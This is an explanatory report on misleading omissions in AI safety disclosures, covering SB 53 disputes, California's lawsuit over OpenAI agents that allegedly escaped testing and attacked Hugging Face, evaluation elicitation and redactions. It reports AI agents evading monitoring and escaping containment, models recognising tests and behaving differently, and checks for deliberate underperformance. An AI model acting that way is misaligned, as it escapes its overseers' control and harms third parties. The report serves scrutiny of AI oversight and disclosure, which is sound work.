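The first public dispute under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

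The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that it did not need them. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

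The company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

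If the Midas Project is right, this is mainly a broken promise. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The penalty section lists noncompliance separately from misleading statements, so California would not have to show that anyone was deceived.

The safety report is harder to call a half-truth, because OpenAI disclosed the condition it was applying. A careful reader could see that the company had not used the safeguards and could disagree with the reason, as the Midas Project did. OpenAI also disclosed that it relied on proxies. The framework may have been more misleading, since someone who read only that document could have believed that every model with high cyber risk would get the safeguards.

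OpenAI's timing also weakens its defense. A company that notices an ambiguity in its safety rules can fix the wording before releasing a model that depends on it. If the new condition changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified version with a justification within 30 days, and a sentence in a safety report would probably not have met that requirement.

OpenAI also said it was "confident" in its compliance. Under *Omnicare*, that opinion could be misleading if the people who wrote the framework had concluded that the safeguards were mandatory, but nothing public shows that they had. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

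### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the new legal requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would give the model a tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

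OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found that the three system cards had no tiers and instead contained assessments under the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, so it had not hidden that danger. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control.

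OpenAI repeated that it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its existing practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This answer would be reasonable if OpenAI had told readers which old ratings corresponded to which new tiers. It is less convincing for loss of control, which apparently had no rating in the old framework.

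Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on what it did internally, and there are three main possibilities:

- **It never assigned tiers.** OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, which SB 53 prohibits regardless of what the system cards stated.
- **It assigned tiers and did not publish them.** It may have kept its promise to assess the models, but SB 53 separately requires a summary of assessments under the framework and their results. Leaving them out would be a pure omission in breach of a duty to disclose.
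- **It treated its older ratings as the assessment.** The dispute would then be about whether those ratings covered what the new framework required, and loss of control would be the hardest category to defend.

The half-truth argument is weaker than the other two because anyone who compared a system card with the May framework could see that four ratings were missing. But it is not hopeless, because someone who read only the system card might have assumed that its long safety assessment covered all the risks OpenAI had promised to assess. OpenAI's statement that it was "publicly sharing findings" through its system cards could have strengthened that impression.

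It also mattered that the missing rating was for loss of control. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment, so readers had a particular reason to want that rating when it released Astra. Omitting the manipulation rating might have attracted much less attention.

Both disputes show the problem with letting companies write the rules that bind them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the standard very low because a company only has to choose a plan, follow it and be honest about it. A vague plan is easier to follow and harder to contradict. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that agencies should be able to set standards and hold companies to them. California's November recommendations also call for the state to set a baseline. Common definitions of terms such as "high risk" would leave less room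 to argue about what a company had promised.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents in which its AI agents escaped from testing. The best known took place in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The allegations described here have not been proved in court.

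The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. OpenAI allegedly gave assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain the models. According to the complaint, the company deliberately removed some protections during training and experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

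If OpenAI promised constant oversight and nobody was watching, the assurance was false. If it accurately described its monitoring but left out that agents had repeatedly evaded that monitoring, the assurance was a half-truth. Dates will matter because an assurance given before the first escape may have been an honest mistake.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening does not explain what counted as a loss of control, which matters because 80 serious intrusions would be far more alarming than a few serious intrusions and dozens of minor errors.

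Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The office had served an investigative subpoena at the end of September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

If that is accurate, it is not necessarily deception. Investigators can see from a redacted page that something is missing, and the complaint shows that Bonta's office knew it had not received everything. A partial answer would be a half-truth if OpenAI had presented it as complete. Otherwise, the main question is whether the company had a lawful reason to withhold the rest, which a court can decide by examining the subpoena and the redactions. SB 53 permits redactions in published documents but gives no general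 right to redact answers to a subpoena.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not just on SB 53, which covers the narrower subject of catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To decide whether a practice is fraudulent, California courts ask whether the public is likely to be deceived and do not require proof that the company meant to deceive. But in a 2006 case against Honda, a California appeals court held that failing to disclose a fact is not likely to deceive anyone if the company had no duty to disclose it. The assurances are therefore important to this part of the case.

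Under the nuisance claim, Bonta could try to prove that OpenAI's testing unreasonably threatened the public, even if the company had described the testing accurately and completely.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than the industry's. It does not help much against the claim about misleading assurances, which depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew.

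SB 53's reporting rules would not have forced OpenAI to reveal the July attack, which the state said did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). If the company had said nothing about the attack or its safeguards, the ban on misleading statements would not have applied.

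### Which authority did the developer tell?

An AI developer may deal with federal testers, California's Office of Emergency Services, one or more attorneys general and the EU AI Office. Boeing could at least argue that the flight-test staff and the training officials belonged to the same agency. A developer that has told federal testers about a dangerous result cannot plausibly claim to have told California or the EU, which are separate governments making different decisions.

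Even within California, information given to one state office may not reach another. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot get the summaries through a records request. The Attorney General and the emergency office may pass on critical incident reports and whistleblower reports, but the analysis does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share.

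Suppose a developer tells the emergency office in a confidential summary that its model escaped from a test environment. The Attorney General, who decides whether to sue, then asks whether the developer has lost control of any model. The developer sends her only its published system cards, which do not mention the escape. The earlier summary may show that the developer was not hiding the escape from everyone, but the developer still has not answered her question, and it has good reason to think she has not seen the summary.

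SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a suitable federal reporting rule, so that a developer can report an incident under that rule instead of filing separately with the state. Once the office does so, a developer that sends a complete report to the federal government can reasonably expect California to accept it. That would not excuse the developer if it later gave a California official a different account.

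Secrecy obligations can prevent a developer from lawfully giving every authority the same information. A federal tester might classify a finding about nuclear weapons, or a contract might bar the developer from describing a vulnerability until it is fixed. In these cases, unequal disclosure is not evidence of bad faith.

The developer can still avoid deceiving the authority that receives less. If the law allows, it should state that it has withheld a relevant result, explain why and name the body that has the result. Officials with the right clearance can then ask for it. If the existence of the test is also secret, the developer can leave out any conclusion that the result would undermine. If a classified test had found a serious nuclear risk, it would be a lie to say "no test has found a serious nuclear risk" and a half-truth to say "our published tests found no serious nuclear risk".

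Leaving out the conclusion might itself reveal something if the developer's earlier reports all included one. The developer could avoid this by stating in every report, whether or not there is a secret finding, that the report does not cover classified tests. Readers would learn less, but they would know not to treat the report as complete.

### When a developer sells a model to the government

A developer that hides a safety problem from a federal customer might also violate the False Claims Act. Suppose a federal agency pays a monthly fee for an AI agent that can run commands on the agency's network. The contract requires the developer to test every update to make sure the agent cannot escape its assigned environment. The developer skips the test for one update and sends its usual bill without telling the agency.

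The Act could apply because the monthly bill is a request for federal money, unlike a system card or an answer to a state regulator. If the developer had supplied the model for a token fee to win future business, there would still be a claim, but three times the government's loss might be a small sum.

Whether the bill is a half-truth under *Escobar* depends on its wording. A bill for "Secure agent service, current tested version" is misleading because the test was skipped. A bill that lists only a contract number and an amount due may not be misleading, and lower courts disagree about such bills, so the same omission could lead to different results in different parts of the country.

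Materiality would probably decide most cases. An agent that can act on a government network is closer to Justice Thomas's example of the gun than to his example of the foreign stapler, because an agency would be unlikely to want an agent that might escape. A late safety report on a model that only summarizes public documents might not matter to the agency.

A breach of the developer's own safety framework would be harder to use. If OpenAI had promised risk tiers in a framework for California regulators but had not published them, a federal agency whose contract never mentioned the framework might have paid anyway. The case would be stronger if the contract incorporated the framework and the agency relied on the tiers to decide where it could safely use the model.

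The developer's state of mind matters too. *SuperValu* would protect the developer if it honestly believed that an ambiguous term required testing only for major updates. The developer would have much less protection if its engineers had warned that the contract covered this update and a manager had decided to bill anyway.

The hardest dispute might be over what the government knew. Federal testers could have discovered the skipped test while the contracting officer kept approving payments without knowing about it. A court following the Third Circuit's broad view in the mumps vaccine case might count the testers' knowledge, even though the officer's payments would be weak evidence of how much the agency cared about the test.

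No court appears to have applied *Escobar* to a hidden breach of an AI safety term. Its existing conditions could easily cover one, especially if the contract required a specific test and the developer described the product as tested when billing for it. Agencies that want this protection should ask for both before they buy the model.

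## Omissions in AI safety reports and outside evaluations

A developer can run the test its customer asked for, report the result truthfully and still give readers a false idea of what the model can do. The result of an AI test depends heavily on how testers run it. A model may fail a task with one prompt and complete it with another, and readers of a system card see only the results the developer chose to include.

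### Facts that change what a result means

| Missing fact | What a reader may wrongly assume |
| --- | --- |
| Which version of the model the developer tested | It was the version people are using |
| How hard the testers tried to draw out the ability (elicitation) | A determined user could not do better |
| How many attempts they made | The result is more certain than it is |
| Which tests or answers they dropped | The results shown are all the results |
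| Whether the model seemed to recognize the test | It would behave the same way in real use |
| What happened after the cutoff date | The result is still true |

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, the research group that had built the benchmark, tested it and got about 10 percent. OpenAI had apparently used more computing power and a different version of the model. The mismatch made the product look better at math than it was. In a safety report, a similar mismatch could make a product look less dangerous than it is, because a developer could test a weak early version for dangerous abilities and release a stronger one.

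Testing only the release version can mislead people too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so a clean test result for the public model could not have revealed anything about it.

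How testers elicit a model's abilities can matter even more than which version they test. In 2024 Google's security researchers repeated a published test of language models' ability to exploit software flaws. They gave the models proper tools and more room to reason, and the top score on one part of the test rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00. A developer that used only the original setup could have honestly reported that the models were nearly harmless.

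Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of disclosing evaluation awareness. In about 13 percent of the conversations in an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some cases. If Anthropic had reported only the good behavior, the card would have been a half-truth.

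Outside testers depend partly on information from the developer to judge whether their results are meaningful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had another AI review GPT-5's reasoning to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading.

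Dropped results are the hardest omissions to spot from outside. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, it found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer to a question as a no. This was probably a mistake, but one answer can matter in a survey that METR already thought was too small. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

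A result can also go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the exact dates of the assessment in its heading, so readers are unlikely to assume it describes later months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes how the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The original rating seems to have been an honest mistake, and Anthropic did what a duty to correct would require, although the correction appeared in a 186-page report.

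In August 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard that would prevent many of these omissions. It covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it identify the model version, describe how they elicited the model's abilities, and give the number of runs. They also state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether their staff disagreed. The standard is voluntary, and a developer can follow it closely for the tests it reports while leaving out another test.

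### "No success in 20 attempts"

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into a simulated company network. The developer truthfully reports in the system card that "the model had no success in 20 attempts".

Even if nothing was omitted, 20 failures in a row are weaker evidence than they look. If the model's real success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^20. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 14 percent, which is the 95 percent upper bound, so the failures are not good evidence against a success rate of 10 percent. At a rate of 14 percent, a criminal who could try 20 times would have about a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once.

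The testers had also made five other attempts, in which they gave the model better tools and much more time. Three succeeded, but the developer omitted all five attempts. Five is a small sample, but if the real success rate were below about 19 percent, three or more successes would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The lowest plausible success rate with strong elicitation is therefore higher than the highest plausible rate with weak elicitation.

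Readers would expect the developer to mention it if the model had broken into the network, so they would conclude that the model never did. The sentence is therefore a half-truth. It would have been a lie if the developer had written that the model failed "in every attempt we made".

Whether the five attempts are material depends on the decision. Suppose the developer's safety framework requires tighter access controls once a model succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Based on the 20 failures alone, the model seems safely below that threshold, but the five other attempts suggest that it is probably above it. A regulator who knew about them would at least ask for more tests.

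The developer's best defense is that the stronger setup was unrealistic. If the testers had given the model the network's passwords, its three successes would be weak evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do. But the defense would fail if they had used tools that any competent hacker has. Either way, the developer could have reported the results and explained why it discounted them.

Suppose the developer had written, "We believe the model cannot reliably break into company networks." Even if the developer sincerely believed this, the opinion would probably still be misleading under *Omnicare*, because readers would assume that the developer's tests supported it and would not expect three recorded break-ins.

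One tempting correction is "The model succeeded in 3 of 25 attempts." This includes every attempt and still misleads, because it averages two different tests. The result is 12 percent, which is below the upper bound from the 20 failures alone. A better version would be:

> The model failed in all 20 attempts with basic prompting but succeeded in 3 of 5 attempts with better tools and more time.

The developer should also state which version it tested and whether it made any other attempts. If the stronger method would help criminals, it can write "with a stronger method that we are withholding for security reasons" and keep the numbers in the report.

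### A close call in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of an opinion published without its basis. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

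METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not a lie, but a reader could not tell whether the company was confident or had nearly reached its early warning threshold. The difference was material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

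This is a mild half-truth compared with the 20-attempt example. Anthropic gave the fuller version to an evaluator that was free to publish its disagreement, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not trying to hide how close the call was. But people who read the public report in August did not learn how close it was until November.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

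- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven, including one that OpenAI had requested.
- **Period.** OpenAI chose June 26 to July 13, although it had disclosed related incidents before and after those dates.
- **Out of scope.** The investigators did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate.
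- **Access.** They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers.
- **Payment.** METR took no money, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms.

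METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. These included a limit of thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. METR paraphrased other excerpts and marked the paraphrases with special brackets.

METR's statement is valuable, but it applies only to METR's conclusions, which answered only the seven questions. If OpenAI knew something alarming about late July, leaving it out would not count as a redaction. METR explained these limits at length, so it did not mislead anyone about them. But OpenAI would be telling a half-truth if it told a regulator, without mentioning the scope, that independent experts had investigated the incident and that no hidden redaction affected their findings.

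Critics argued that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that nobody should call the result independent when OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite METR back. They also objected that, to analyze the evidence, the team relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had been involved in the incident. METR acknowledged some of this. It wrote that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report, but it stood by its conclusions.

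The best argument for limited access comes from the investigation itself. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR noted that the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler and broader search. METR traced a random sample of messages and estimated that the larger set covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant communication.

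In the urn experiments, receivers were too trusting when senders chose which balls to show. METR could ask for more information and check how much was missing, which the public could not have done. If METR had refused anything short of full access, OpenAI would have had no obvious duty to let it in, and the public might have had only the company's own account. Limited access was therefore better than none, but it should not be an excuse for leaving the excluded questions unanswered. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* suggests that the question about a wider pattern was a good one.

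### Two sets of terms for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. The terms the two companies later announced were quite different.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR would publish its own risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team received company equipment and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's risk assessment staff do. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations, each with its own scope.

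| Term | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Six METR employees, with lesser access for other groups | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Limited pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Within an agreed scope, in a secure on-site environment |
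| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Within preset categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls in them | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

An evaluation with narrow terms can still be useful. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the specific job of reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behavior such as deception, and six weeks may be enough for that. Apollo has the harder task of determining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Other researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer.

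Apollo's right to explain its limits is therefore especially important. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. If Apollo finds no sign of sabotage after four months, readers will need to know whether it could have found any. Without that right, "Apollo found no evidence of sabotage" could mislead people much as "no success in 20 attempts" could.

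NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts Altman's promise of "employee level" access with the much more restrictive pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program and praised the choice of evaluators. But he noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, an industry agreement to work with outside evaluators, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Since anyone can compare the pledge with the pilot's terms, this looks more like an unkept promise than a deception. OpenAI could still keep the promise after the pilot.

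Anthropic's broader access, which it has compared to having bank examiners work inside the banks they oversee, also has critics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that accounting rules would disqualify many such people from an audit.

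METR's reviews are some evidence against the worry about independence, since METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disagreed about the early warning threshold in November. They do not resolve the worry about authority, because Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators after a bad report, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. Anthropic plans to propose by mid-December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

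### What employees may tell an evaluator

Evaluators also need people to explain the documents and tell them which ones are missing. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the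 firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a legitimate rule about confidential files while trying to give an evaluator an honest answer. Outsiders cannot judge who was right without knowing what the rule required and what the three shared.

The effect on other employees depends less on who was right. An engineer who is unsure which answers could get her fired will probably say less. During the August investigation, METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming. If an engineer now gives a short answer, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether she knows nothing more or is afraid to say more. The company could end up withholding a fact without any manager deciding to.

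OpenAI's November terms include a section on employee discussions and attestation, so it has at least recognized the issue. A good rule would list the subjects that staff can discuss without permission and name someone who can quickly approve others. It would also protect employees who make an honest mistake about what they may discuss. SB 53 does not protect these discussions, because its whistleblower provisions cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to a private evaluator.

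### What flagged redactions can and cannot fix

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious people and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

The case for secrecy is strongest for dangerous biology. If a model produced a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous, publishing the transcript could do permanent harm. That risk justifies withholding the method, but it rarely justifies withholding the fact that the model succeeded. Security is also a strong reason for secrecy, but often a temporary one, because a developer can disclose a flaw once it is fixed.

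Protecting trade secrets is the weakest of the three reasons for withholding information from a regulator, because officials can usually keep a document confidential. It is a better reason for withholding information from the public. It is also the easiest of the three to abuse, since a fact that embarrasses a company often hurts its business too.

METR's longer assessment of Anthropic, which studied how much AI had accelerated the company's research, shows how hard it can be to separate these reasons. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3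 or 3 times.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial, but it is also partly about safety, because faster competitors could make the danger worse. The redacted evidence would have helped the public judge how serious that danger was.

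METR could still publish its main conclusions. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers should be able to tell that the public evidence is incomplete. SB 53 similarly requires developers to flag redactions in the documents they publish.

Readers cannot check a conclusion that rests on hidden evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR was hinting that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator could reduce this uncertainty by stating whether the hidden evidence made the risk look higher or lower overall. Mowshowitz also endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let officials see the evidence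 without making it public.

It also matters who decides what to redact. Anthropic redacts only material in preset categories, but it decides what belongs in them. METR can challenge the redactions by commenting on them. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, it had the unredacted version and assessed both the scope of the redactions and the company's public reasons for them. A neutral person who could overrule the company would be a stronger safeguard.

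A label can't reveal a fact that the evaluator never received. Suppose METR reviewed the developer's network test and nobody mentioned the five attempts with better tools. METR could truthfully write that no redaction had affected its conclusions, and its name would make the developer's claim of "no success in 20 attempts" more convincing. METR would do better to ask in writing for every run, including abandoned ones, and have a senior manager sign the answer. If the developer then listed only 20 runs and said there were no others, it could not defend the answer as literally true.
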